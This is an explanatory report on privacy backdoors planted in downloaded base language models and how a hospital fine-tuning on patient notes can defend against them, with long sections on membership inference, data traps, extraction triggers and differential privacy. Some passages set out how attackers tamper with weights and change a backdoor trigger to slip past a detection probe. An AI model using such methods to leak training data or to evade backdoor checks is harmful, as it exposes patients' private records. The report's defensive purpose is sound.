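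Part of LoRA's protection may come from learning less, since its loss was higher. But *SOFT* (2025) found that LoRA still protected better against membership inference when Pythia-6.9B was trained to the same level of performance with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, also found that LoRA memorized significantly less than full fine-tuning while doing its task well. A hospital may lose little quality by using LoRA, because preliminary results cited in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) suggest that it can match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

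All three of those works concern untampered models, and even on those, LoRA does not guarantee privacy. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen membership attacks on published LoRA models. The attacker can also download the untampered base model and measure how much fine-tuning improved the prediction of a given record. On Llama-2 fine-tuned on MedQA, a set of medical questions, the best attack ranked a random training record above a random record from outside the training set 77.5% of the time, even though the training settings were chosen to avoid overfitting.

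### How a frozen base can help the attacker

Freezing the base model also preserves whatever the attacker did to it. Liu and colleagues built their attack around this. The hospital's few trainable weights have to work with the frozen ones, so an attacker who prepares the frozen part well can steer what the trainable part learns. They fine-tuned clean and tampered copies of GPT-2 by several cheap methods and measured the detection rate at 1% false alarms:

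| What the victim trains | Enron emails, clean → tampered | PubMed abstracts | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias terms only (BitFit) | 4.6% → 3.9% | 2.0% → 6.7% | 6.0% → 50.7% |
| Adapters | 8.5% → 16.2% | 11.5% → 92.3% | 16.6% → 96.9% |
| Top layers only | 6.3% → 21.7% | 0.02% → 80.9% | 4.3% → 74.8% |

Tampering raised the rate in eight of the nine cases. The 0.02% figure is lower than guessing would give, so it may be a misprint. These models were trained on the data 20 times, which is a lot and probably raised all the rates.

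BitFit leaked less than the other fine-tuning methods on a tampered base model. On a clean base, it learned less than full fine-tuning, with a perplexity of 35.7 on the Penn Treebank compared with 27.7. BitFit's perplexity was only 23.2 on the tampered base, so a hospital that tried it on both bases and compared text quality would have good reason to prefer the tampered one.

An attacker who knows the fine-tuning method in advance can strengthen the attack. In Liu and colleagues' version, the attacker attaches untrained adapters of the recommended type, freezes them, and trains the base model with them in place. When the victim later attaches its own adapters, the model already fits this kind of text at the first step and can start memorizing individual records. The gain was slight. When the attacker used only the loss, the chance of ranking a member above a non-member on the Enron emails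 rose from 55.0% with a clean base to 55.3% with the basic attack and 55.6% with this one.

Knowing the fine-tuning method mattered more for the lagging model, which has to learn slowly so that the victim trains for longer. The attacker slows it down by shrinking some of its weights, and this worked best on the weights to which the victim's adapters or LoRA matrices attach. The hospital can keep the attacker from knowing the method by choosing its own and ignoring the instructions on the model's page.

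LoRA has helped least against text extraction. When the victim of Zhang and colleagues' attack switched from full fine-tuning to LoRA, the average share of each reply that matched a true query went from 29.8% to 30.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 43.3% to 40.0% for Llama3.1-8B. The backdoor survives because LoRA doesn't change the weights that make the model answer a special instruction with whatever users tend to write. The LoRA matrices only have to learn what the hospital's notes look like, which is part of what the hospital is training them for.

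### Attackers who supply the trainable part or see the gradients

A publisher can get around the freeze by providing the trainable weights as well. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, built data traps into an adapter that sits beside the model's first layer. Each trap is meant to capture one training text and then stop changing, because most language models are trained with the Adam optimizer, which blends each gradient with earlier ones and would scramble a trap that activated twice. The model's next normalization step cancels the adapter's output, so the model works as usual. The attacker recovered 59% to 79% of the training texts from the change in the adapter's weights.

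Shi and colleagues tested this in federated learning, where the server normally hands out the adapter. The hospital trains alone, but if it started from an adapter that came with the download and later released the trained version, the base model's publisher could make the same before-and-after comparison. A full fine-tuning run is longer than a federated round, which might stop the traps from working. The hospital doesn't have to rely on that, because it can create its own adapter or LoRA matrices with random starting values.

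MineGrad, Sami and colleagues' attack on LoRA, recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from most of the models they tried. Choosing a small rank did not help, because the attack worked as well with several layers at rank 2 as with one layer at rank 16. But MineGrad assumes much more access than a publisher has. The server receives the gradient from a single batch and can reset the LoRA matrices before every round, while the publisher at best sees weights that combine thousands of updates.

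Even with these advantages, the attack recovers a smaller share of the tokens when more texts are mixed together. It recovered at least 97.8% of tokens with eight texts in a batch, but only 41.6% to 52.2% with 64. The hospital's finished model mixes the effects of every batch in the training run.

Access to gradients is dangerous even when nobody has tampered with the model. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) recovered up to 92.9% of the training text from gradients alone.

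### Leaving the notes out of the loss

Zhang and colleagues' attack works only if the model learns to predict the notes, and the hospital can switch that off. For one training example made up of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In the version of the TRL library they used, every $m_t$ is 1 by default. *Masking* the query means setting $m_t$ to 0 for every token of the note and leaving it at 1 for the summary. The model still uses the note to predict each word of the summary, but it is no longer trained to predict the note itself.

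Masking cut the average match for the tampered Qwen2.5-7B from 29.8% to 5.2%, and the best match in ten tries from 63.5% to 14.3%. With masking, the tampered model leaked less than a clean model trained without it, which scored 13.4% and 27.4%. Some of the remaining 5.2% is probably coincidence, because the attacker supplies the opening word, and an invented question that starts with "What" will often share a few more words with a real one. Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether masking made the model's answers worse, but it takes no extra computing.

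The summaries remain exposed because the model still learns to write them. Zhang and colleagues consider queries the more valuable target, since anyone who has a query can get a good response from another model. But for a hospital, the summary is nearly as sensitive as the note because it includes the diagnosis and treatment. A publisher could presumably train a base model to repeat responses instead of queries, though nobody seems to have published such an attack.

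Other attacks don't depend on this part of the loss. Feng and Tramèr computed their classifiers' loss only on the category, but the data traps still captured whole questions because the gradient carries the input. Tampered model code like Li and colleagues' adds its own training task, so the hospital's mask wouldn't apply to that task.

### Stopping early

Each extra pass over the notes makes the model more likely to memorize them, and Zhang and colleagues' extraction worked better as the number of passes increased. Their main experiments used five passes, which they describe as common. A hospital that gets acceptable summaries after two should stop there.

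A fixed limit on training passes counters the lagging model, which depends on the hospital training until performance is good enough. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the lagging model ended up with either poor performance or a high privacy risk, so a hospital that stops at its limit gets a poor model, which it can discard. The accelerated model is harder to counter because it does more damage in the same number of passes. However, it also performs well sooner, so a hospital that monitors performance as well may be able to stop earlier.

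The usual settings for preventing overfitting have a mixed record. *Weight decay* shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Liu and colleagues used an unusually high level of it while fine-tuning with LoRA on the Enron emails. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the attack still identified 38.3% of the training examples with a clean base model and 85.6% with a tampered one. Ran and colleagues tried four defenses on untampered base models, and only two lowered the risk while keeping the model useful: *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, and leaving certain layers out of the fine-tuning. Neither has a published test on a tampered base model.

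### Removing what the model doesn't need

A backdoor can't leak a record that was never in the training data. A hospital that wants summaries of discharge notes can leave out psychiatric and HIV clinic notes if the model doesn't need them, and can replace names, addresses and record numbers with placeholders. This protects the removed information from every attack described so far, including those that use tampered code. *SOFT* also proposes letting the owner obscure only part of the data.

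Removing identifiers has a known weakness, since a rare disease and an admission date may identify a patient without a name. Liu and colleagues warn of another, that a masked copy of the data may already be public. In their test, the attacker trained the base model on a masked copy of the Enron emails, and the victim then fine-tuned it on the originals, using differential privacy at a very strict setting. The base model had already learned the text around each gap, so fine-tuning mainly had to fill in what was missing. The attacker extracted three email addresses, while the same procedure with a clean base model exposed none.

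The attacker recovered only three addresses and needed a masked copy of the same emails to do it, but the remedy is simple. A hospital that releases masked notes should always use the masked version for its own training too. Liu and colleagues conclude that unless an organization can ensure this, it isn't safe to publish the masked copy.

*Deduplication* removes repeated passages, which models memorize more easily. Hospital notes contain a lot of repeated text because staff copy earlier notes into new ones. On the Penn Treebank, heavier deduplication lowered the detection rate, but a tampered model with the heaviest deduplication still leaked more than a clean model with none. Heavier deduplication also made the tampered model harder to detect and the fine-tuned model worse at predicting text.

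Heavier deduplication raised the detection rate when Liu and colleagues let the attacker test the deduplicated passages instead of the originals. They suggest that each remaining passage stands out more in a smaller dataset. The benefit of deduplication may also depend on the training method, as Wang and Li found that duplication did not affect memorization under LoRA the way it does under full fine-tuning. Deduplication is worth doing for notes that staff have copied many times, but it won't compensate for a base model that the hospital doesn't trust.

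### Who can query the result

The hospital's last decision is whom to let near the finished model, and with what kind of access. The options differ a good deal in which attacks they leave open:

| Access | Reading a data trap | Membership from the loss | Making the model repeat its training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Public interface that returns probabilities | Shown only for a very simple network | Possible | Possible |
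| Public interface that returns text only | Not shown | Much harder | Possible |
| Text only, for named partners | Not shown | Much harder | Possible for a partner, or someone with a partner's account |
| Internal use | Only for insiders and intruders | Only for insiders and intruders | Only for insiders and intruders |

Publishing the weights is the riskiest choice, and the hospital can't undo it. Publishing only the LoRA matrices is little safer. Their description usually names the base model, so an attacker can combine the two and study the complete model for as long as they like.

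An interface hides the weights, which removes most of the danger from data traps. Feng and Tramèr did recover a captured image from a small network through queries, by sending inputs of the form $(c, 0, \dots, 0)$ and looking for the value of $c$ at which the trap switched on. That happens when $w_1 c + b = 0$, so $c = -b/w_1$. Repeating this for each input number gives all the trap's weights up to a common factor, and therefore the image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and each switching point can take as few as two queries, so the whole attack needed fewer than 10,000. The attacker has to set exact numerical inputs, so the attack does not work through an interface that accepts only words.

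If the interface returns probabilities, membership inference remains practical. Wen and colleagues tested several ways of giving the attacker less to work with, on the same records and model as before, after full fine-tuning:

| What the attacker queries | Clean | Tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model, all probabilities | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Model rounded to 8 bits | 4.9% | 69.6% |
| Model rounded to 4 bits | 4.5% | 15.0% |
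| Only the five most likely words and their probabilities | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Watermarked output | 4.8% | 71.3% |

Rounding the finished model to 4 bits helped most, but it raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 3.19 to 3.58, reducing quality more than QLoRA did. Rounding to 8 bits did not affect Zhang and colleagues' extraction. Showing only the top five probabilities halved the rate for the tampered model, but an attacker may be able to undo that protection. Some interfaces let users make chosen words more or less likely, and a user can work out the hidden probabilities by adjusting this setting repeatedly.

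Returning no probabilities is simpler. Ran and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the OpenAI and Hugging Face interfaces did not return the internal values needed for loss-based attacks on a chosen text. A hospital running its own server has to check whether that server exposes these values, and should switch off probabilities and word adjustments unless the partners have a real use for them.

Text-only access doesn't stop an attacker from asking the model to repeat its training data, so the hospital may also want to limit the number of queries. Zhang and colleagues' practical attack collects up to 100,000 replies with 50 opening words, and up to 600,000 with 300. At 200 queries a day, one account would need 500 days to collect 100,000 replies. The limit reduces how much the attacker gets, but even the first few replies can be revealing. With a correct opening word, the best of ten replies from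 the tampered Qwen2.5-7B matched, on average, 63.5% of a real training query.

The hospital could also compare each reply with its training notes before sending it, and block any long passage that appears in them but not in the note the user submitted. Zhang and colleagues list such filters as future work. A filter would catch only close copies, and an attacker could use it to confirm that a suspected passage was in the data by getting the model to write it out and seeing the server block it. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work on leaks through data filters of this kind.

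Restricting the model to internal use limits the threat to staff and intruders, and is the obvious choice for a model meant only to help the hospital's own doctors. But the hospital in the example wanted to help other hospitals that couldn't build a model themselves, and internal use would defeat that purpose. Giving those partners named accounts, with text-only replies, a daily query limit and a log of every query, keeps most of the benefit. An attacker could still get in with a partner's stolen password, but the limit would restrict how fast they could query the model, and the log would record what they asked.

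## The case for differential privacy

A query limit slows an attacker down, but it doesn't cap what a persistent one can eventually learn. Supporters of differential privacy want the hospital to train in a way that limits the leak from any base model, instead of sorting base models into safe and unsafe ones. Feng and Tramèr reach much the same conclusion from the attacker's side, writing that anyone assessing the privacy of a deployed model has to allow for "worst-case weights".

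### What the definition requires

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, not of a finished model. Suppose the hospital trained twice, once with a certain record and once without it. The procedure adds random noise, so each run could produce many different models. The procedure is differentially private if each possible model is almost as likely in one run as in the other. Someone who studies the finished model then can't tell with much confidence whether the record was used.

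Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number ε is the *privacy budget*. If ε and δ were both zero, the data would have no influence on the model. At ε = 1, adding the record can make a result at most $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely, apart from an additional probability of up to δ.

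The term δ allows an exception, which has to be very small. A procedure that picked one of 10,000 patient notes at random and published it would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000. Abadi and colleagues therefore want δ to be less than one divided by the number of records. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) adds that the usual methods, which add Gaussian noise, don't fail by publishing a record outright, because a looser limit still holds when they exceed the one set by ε.

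The definition assumes a very strong attacker. Abadi and colleagues allow for one who knows the whole training procedure, reads the final weights and even controls all the other records. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no computation on the trained model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The guarantee is therefore the same whether the attacker sends a million queries, downloads the weights or uses an attack that nobody has invented yet.

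### How DP-SGD works

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is *DP-SGD*, which Abadi and colleagues developed from earlier versions. It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. **Sample a batch.** Each record enters the batch independently, with the same small probability $q$.
2. **Compute a separate gradient for each record.** Ordinary training needs only the total for the batch.
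3. **Clip each gradient.** If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$ without changing its direction. With $C = 1$, the gradient $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$.
4. **Add noise.** Sum the clipped gradients and add to every entry a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$. The hospital chooses σ, the *noise multiplier*.
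5. **Update the weights** with the noisy sum, divided by the expected batch size $m$.
6. **Account for the total.** Every step uses the private data, so every step adds to ε.

One step is therefore

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\eta}{m}\left(\sum_{z \in B} \mathrm{clip}_C\big(\nabla L(\theta, z)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ stands for the noise and the other symbols have the same meaning as in ordinary training.

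The noise in differential privacy protects against a data trap by corrupting the division the attacker uses to recover the record. Clipping alone wouldn't stop the trap, because it shrinks the gradients for the weights and the bias by the same factor, which leaves the result of the division unchanged. A trap for a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 weights and a bias, so a gradient of length $C$ has entries of about $C/55$ on average. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on each entry is typically about 55 times larger than the signal, and every later step adds more noise.

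The accounting took longer to get right. Adding up the ε of each step gives a total far above 10,000 for an accurate network (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023, *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*), which is worthless as a guarantee. Abadi and colleagues found a much tighter calculation that uses the shape of the noise and the fact that the attacker doesn't know which batches contained the record. In their example, each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 0.00001 and training lasts 10,000 steps. The best earlier method gave ε = 9.34, and theirs gave 1.26 for the same run.

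Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, so the hospital has to choose the number of steps first and use it to calculate the noise. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the hospital may stop early but can't go past that number without exceeding the budget.

### Why the starting weights don't matter

The algorithm that Abadi and colleagues published starts training from random weights, but its privacy proof doesn't rely on that randomness, so the proof also covers weights an attacker has designed. *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2024) lists the initial weights among the algorithm's inputs.

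At the first training step, adding one patient's note to the batch changes the sum of clipped gradients by that note's clipped gradient, which has length at most $C$. Even if a publisher designed the weights to give the note a raw gradient of length one million, clipping would cut it to $C$. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$ regardless of the weights. To tell whether the note was in the batch, an attacker therefore has to distinguish two bell curves with that standard deviation and centers at most $C$ apart, and $\sigma$ limits how well anyone can do this, whatever the base model.

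The first step produces the starting weights for the second, and the same argument applies again. Abadi and colleagues build this into their accounting by taking the worst case over all possible weights at each step. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) go further in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* and let the attacker choose a new question about the data at every step, after seeing all the earlier answers. A publisher who sets the weights once, before training, has much less freedom than this attacker.

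The argument requires the base model to be fixed before anyone uses the private data. If the publisher had already obtained some of the hospital's notes and trained on them, the base model would contain information that the hospital's noise would not hide. A milder form of this problem arises if the hospital picks the best of five base models by fine-tuning each on its notes without noise, because the choice then depends on the notes.

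Tampering with the base model can still help an attacker learn more, up to the limit set by differential privacy. In an ordinary model, a record's gradient overlaps with those of many other records, so an attacker usually learns less than the guarantee permits. Feng and Tramèr's single-record backdoor directs almost all of the clipped gradient to one unit, and only when the target record is present, which is the worst case in the privacy proof. Their attack came close to the limit. A hospital that distrusts the model's publisher should therefore assume that an attacker could learn about as much as ε allows.

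### What ε means for the detection rate

The detection rate at 1% false alarms gives ε a concrete meaning. Let α be the share of non-members the attacker wrongly flags and β the share of members it misses. Kairouz and colleagues prove that a procedure satisfies the definition exactly when every possible attack obeys both

$$e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha + e^{\varepsilon}\beta \ge 1 - \delta$$

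The detection rate is $t = 1 - \beta$. Putting $1 - t$ in place of β and rearranging gives two upper limits:

$$t \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad t \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \alpha)$$

The attacker has to respect both, so the lower one counts. With α at 1% and δ close to zero, the limits are:

| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$ | $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \alpha)$ | Most members an attacker could find among 1,000 |
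|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 63.6% | 27 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 86.6% | 74 |
| 4 | 55% | 98.2% | 546 |
| 8 | Over 100% | 99.97% | All or nearly all |

Random guessing would find 10. At ε = 1 the attacker does little better, and at ε = 8 the definition rules out almost nothing.

These limits hold for any procedure with the given ε and δ, including some that protect privacy much less well than DP-SGD. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, argue that a single pair of ε and δ overstates the privacy risk. For one DP-SGD run, the pair alone implied that an attacker could identify at most 99.95% of members at a 10% false-alarm rate. A full analysis of the same run lowered that limit to 61%.

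For most DP-SGD runs, the attacker's task is very close to deciding which of two bell curves a single number came from, when the centers are a distance μ apart. The limit is then

$$t \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \mu\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Gomez and colleagues list the μ that corresponds to each ε. At δ = 0.00001, ε = 8 corresponds to μ = 1.67. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the limit at 1% false alarms is $\Phi(-0.66)$, or about 26%. The same calculation gives about 2.0% for ε = 1, 3.4% for ε = 2 and 8.0% for ε = 4. As a rule of thumb, the approximation is good when σ is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps.

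A hospital that trains with DP-SGD at ε = 8 has more protection than the definition alone suggests, though an attacker who identifies 26% of the training set's members is still a serious problem. The hospital should check δ before comparing two values of ε. Gomez and colleagues show that ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

A low detection rate can also hide near-certain exposure of a few people. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) tabulates how far an attack can beat guessing when it must raise very few false alarms. At μ = 1, which is roughly ε = 4, and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the best attack can find about three in 1,000 members, almost 33 times as many as guessing would. If members and non-members were equally common, about 97% of the people the attacker named would be members.

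The guarantee also limits data extraction. Gomez and colleagues explain that the curve that bounds detection rates also bounds an attacker's chance of reconstructing part of a record, with the false-alarm rate replaced by the chance of guessing correctly without the model. An attacker has a one in ten billion chance of guessing a random ten-digit record number. At ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, access to the model can raise this to at most about one in 97,000. But if the attacker already has a 1% chance of guessing a patient's diagnosis, the definition alone allows the model to raise that to near certainty at ε = 8. A loose budget therefore protects random numbers far better than it does guessable facts.

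### Where the guarantee weakens

All these figures are for one record, and a patient may have many. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give patients as an example of people who contribute several records each. In the Enron emails they used, the median sender had written two messages and the most active one 5,049. If a procedure satisfies the definition for single records with ε and δ, the standard guarantee for someone with $k$ records is

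$$\left(k\varepsilon,\;\; \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\right)$$

If a model is trained with ε = 1 for each note, the guarantee for a patient with ten notes is ε = 10, and δ grows by a factor of about 12,800. If δ was 0.00001 for one note, it is about 0.13 for the patient, which is far too high. Tighter formulas exist for DP-SGD, but protection still weakens with each additional note.

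Chua and colleagues test two remedies. The hospital can limit each patient to a fixed number of notes and calculate the noise for that number. Or it can make the patient the unit of training by drawing a batch of patients, averaging the gradients over some of each patient's notes, and clipping each average. Every patient then gets the same ε, however many notes they have. Neither remedy covers a patient's details in someone else's notes, such as a mother's details in her baby's notes. Ponomareva and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right unit for text is hard.

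The proof also assumes that a record affects only its own gradient. *Batch normalization*, common in older image models, breaks this assumption because it adjusts each record's values using the average over the whole batch. Removing one record changes the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient separately no longer limits the record's total effect. The layer also saves running averages of the private data in the model file without adding noise. Transformers mostly use *layer normalization*, which meets the assumption because it treats each record separately. A loss that compares pairs of records also breaks the assumption.

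Some newer language models mix records in less obvious ways. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and in one version the sub-networks select their tokens from the whole batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this leaks information between users. It also reports finding more than 200 models on Hugging Face that leaked information between users by accident because of how they rounded numbers to save memory. The paper shows that an attacker who can edit a model's structure can make it copy one user's output into another user's reply. These findings are about models answering queries, but similar mixing during training would undermine the guarantee.

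Code that the publisher supplies is a greater danger than the weights. If the code only computed the loss on one note, the guarantee would hold even if that calculation were malicious, because clipping comes afterwards. But ordinary program code could also keep a note in memory and let it influence the gradients of hundreds of later notes, write it directly into a part of the model that gets no noise, or switch the noise off. Differential privacy covers any weights the publisher might choose, but not a training program the publisher controls, so the hospital still has to load the weights into model code from a source it trusts.

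Another leak comes from *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer adjusts by trial and error, such as the learning rate. If the hospital trains 20 versions on its notes and releases the best, the other 19 have also used the private data. Ponomareva and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of settings can reveal information about unusual records in small models. By simple addition, 20 runs at ε = 0.5 give a total of ε = 10. More refined methods choose the number of runs at random, and their total ε grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs. Tuning on public data adds nothing to ε. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) still describes accounting for tuning as the ideal, so a published ε may not include it.

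Programmers also make mistakes in clipping and adding noise, which Nasr and colleagues call common and hard to detect. One likely mistake is to rely on the gradient clipping that most training programs already offer. As Abadi and colleagues note, ordinary training usually clips the average over the batch, which keeps training stable but doesn't limit the influence of any single record. Another mistake is to add noise only to weights with nonzero gradients, which Ponomareva and colleagues warn against. A language model has a separate row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If the rows for unused tokens stayed unchanged, anyone comparing the model with its base could see whether the name of a rare disease appeared in the notes.

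Abadi and colleagues' proof assumes that each record enters each batch independently. They say that in practice developers shuffle the data and cut it into batches because this is faster, but an ε calculated for independent sampling doesn't strictly apply to shuffled data.

A hospital can test its program by attacking it. If the attack succeeds more often than ε allows, the program has a bug. Earlier tests needed thousands of training runs, but one by Nasr and colleagues needs only two. It also found bugs that older tests would have missed, although passing it doesn't prove that a program is correct.

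### What the guarantee doesn't hide

Differential privacy hides the effect of any one record on the model, but the model can still reveal patterns that many records share. Suppose the notes show that people who take a certain drug and develop a cough usually have a particular side effect. Someone who knows that a neighbor takes the drug and coughs could use the model to infer that the neighbor probably has the side effect. The same inference would be possible even if the neighbor had never been to the hospital, so this isn't a leak under the guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues argue that a model that allowed no such inferences would have learned nothing useful.

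For the same reason, the guarantee gives little protection to a secret that appears in many records. If staff pasted the password for a shared account into 500 notes, the model could learn it as easily as it learns a common phrase. This may be how Liu and colleagues extracted three masked email addresses at ε = 0.05, since the same address can appear in many emails. Differential privacy is therefore not a substitute for removing identifiers.

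### Fine-tuning language models with DP-SGD

DP-SGD is demanding for large models because it needs a separate gradient for every record, and in full fine-tuning each gradient has one entry per model weight. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three less demanding options: training only the final layer, training LoRA matrices, and training a *soft prompt*, a short series of learned numbers placed before the user's text in the model's input. All three apply DP-SGD to a small set of trained numbers and keep all other weights frozen.

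LoRA doesn't change the privacy guarantee. *DP-SAPF* (2026), a paper on image generation, includes a theorem that full fine-tuning and LoRA have the same ε and δ if the clipping limit, noise, sampling rate and number of steps are the same. But LoRA reduces the total noise. DP-SGD adds noise to every trained entry, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of entries, while the length of the clipped gradient never exceeds $C$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the noise has a length of about $4096\,\sigma C$ under full fine-tuning and about $256\,\sigma C$ under LoRA at rank 8, which is 16 times shorter. The guarantee holds even if the frozen base model has been tampered with.

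Large batches also help, because DP-SGD adds noise once per batch and averaging over more records dilutes it. Ponomareva and colleagues found that, with enough data, doubling the batch size almost halves the noise in the average gradient for the same ε and number of steps. Each step also takes more computing, since it processes twice as many records. A hospital with limited memory can process a large batch in small groups, add up the clipped gradients, and add the noise once at the end.

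As an example of current practice, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) used LoRA and large batches throughout, and each model took about 24 hours to train on a single Nvidia A100, a data-center chip. LoRA multiplies its correction by a fixed scaling factor, and the experiments set the number that determines this factor to 512 instead of the 32 used in ordinary training. This gives the trained matrices more influence without increasing the noise in the gradients. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) also combined DP-SGD with LoRA. At ε = 10, membership attacks on an untampered Llama model with one billion parameters did little better than guessing.

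Most recent research tries to recover some of the quality lost to the noise. *DP-SelFT* (Dong, 2026) generates synthetic text with differential privacy and uses it to choose which of the model's parameters to train. The selection step can reuse this text without any further loss of privacy. Dong says that earlier methods left a substantial gap with ordinary fine-tuning, and reports better results than existing methods at the same ε. Other research extends differential privacy beyond plain fine-tuning. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to training from rewards, with each prompt as the protected unit, and cites a 2026 method for private distillation.

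The hospital doesn't have to write this software itself. Opacus, a PyTorch library, implements DP-SGD and rejects models with batch normalization. Google's accounting library calculates how much noise a given privacy budget requires, and Gomez and colleagues provide a free program that converts the result into μ. Küchler and colleagues released a tool that can prove a model keeps the records in a batch separate, although they built it for models that answer queries.

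With these tools, the hospital might proceed as follows:

1. Choose the patient as the protected unit, and set δ well below one divided by the number of patients.
2. Load the downloaded weights into a trusted library's own version of the model, and create new LoRA matrices.
3. Use public medical text to choose the learning rate and the clipping limit. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest turning the noise off and lowering the limit until quality starts to drop slightly. On the real notes, a run without noise would have no guarantee at all.
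4. Fix ε, the batch size and the number of steps, and let the accounting library calculate σ.
5. Train once on the real notes, and record every other use of them, including any that ε doesn't cover.

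## Whether checks work against a publisher who expects them

DP-SGD's guarantee holds even if the publisher knows the hospital will use it. But checks on the downloaded model look for signs of tampering, and a publisher who knows which signs the hospital looks for can try not to leave them. Skeptics expect a determined publisher to succeed. Supporters of inspection reply that avoiding every sign is hard and that most attackers won't be so careful.

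### A probe that worked until the trigger changed

Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test of this on a privacy backdoor. They tried a check on their own attack, then changed the attack to get past it. In the check, a developer asks the fine-tuned model for its training queries and compares the replies with the real ones. The original trigger was a long English instruction to copy out a training query that begins with a given word. A developer wouldn't know the exact wording, so the check used a shorter request with the same meaning.

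Zhang and colleagues then trained another tampered model and sent it the same probe. This model's trigger was "abc ijk xyz" followed by the opening word. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B and the private data was Dolly.

| Model | Request | Best match in ten replies | Training queries recovered word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original trigger | 27.4% | 9.1% |
| Clean | Reworded probe | 22.6% | 4.6% |
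| Backdoor with the English trigger | Its own trigger | 63.5% | 39.6% |
| Backdoor with the English trigger | Reworded probe | 36.9% | 26.7% |
| Backdoor with the meaningless trigger | Its own trigger | 47.5% | 35.9% |
| Backdoor with the meaningless trigger | Reworded probe | 22.0% | 6.2% |

The match is twice the length of the opening that a reply shares with a real query, divided by the combined length of the reply and the query, so an exact copy scores 100%. The probe exposed the English trigger, with a best match of 36.9% against 22.6% for a clean model. With the meaningless trigger, the best match was 22.0%, close to the clean model's, but the attacker could still recover 35.9% of the queries. Changing the trigger reduced the number of queries recovered by about a tenth. The model's score on general knowledge didn't fall.

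The probe worked on the English trigger because the model had learned to respond to requests with that meaning, so a tester who guessed the meaning got part of the effect. If the trigger is a meaningless phrase, the tester has no meaning to guess. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens also allows about $10^{31}$ six-token phrases, too many to try one by one. So if the hospital asks for training data in plain English and gets harmless replies, it has ruled out very little beyond triggers that resemble its request.

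Zhang and colleagues used one model, one dataset and one wording of the probe. The 6.2% in the last row is slightly above the clean model's 4.6%, but the gap is too small to act on without repeated runs. The result also covers only guessing the trigger by meaning, not other ways to look for it.

A nonsense phrase is also easy to notice when the attacker sends it. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024), which describes a different data-leaking backdoor, recommends scanning prompts for random-looking strings and removing them before they reach a language model. It acknowledges that more covert attacks could evade this filter. For instance, a publisher could probably defeat both the filter and the probe by choosing ordinary words in a combination nobody would type by chance.

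### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Probably the strongest recent result for the defenders is a scanner that recovers triggers without guessing them. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes how it works:

1. **Extract memorized text.** When prompted with the special markers that structure a chat, a backdoored model tends to output pieces of the data that planted the backdoor. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that such methods can often recover whole examples, trigger included.
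2. **Pick out suspicious strings** from this text.
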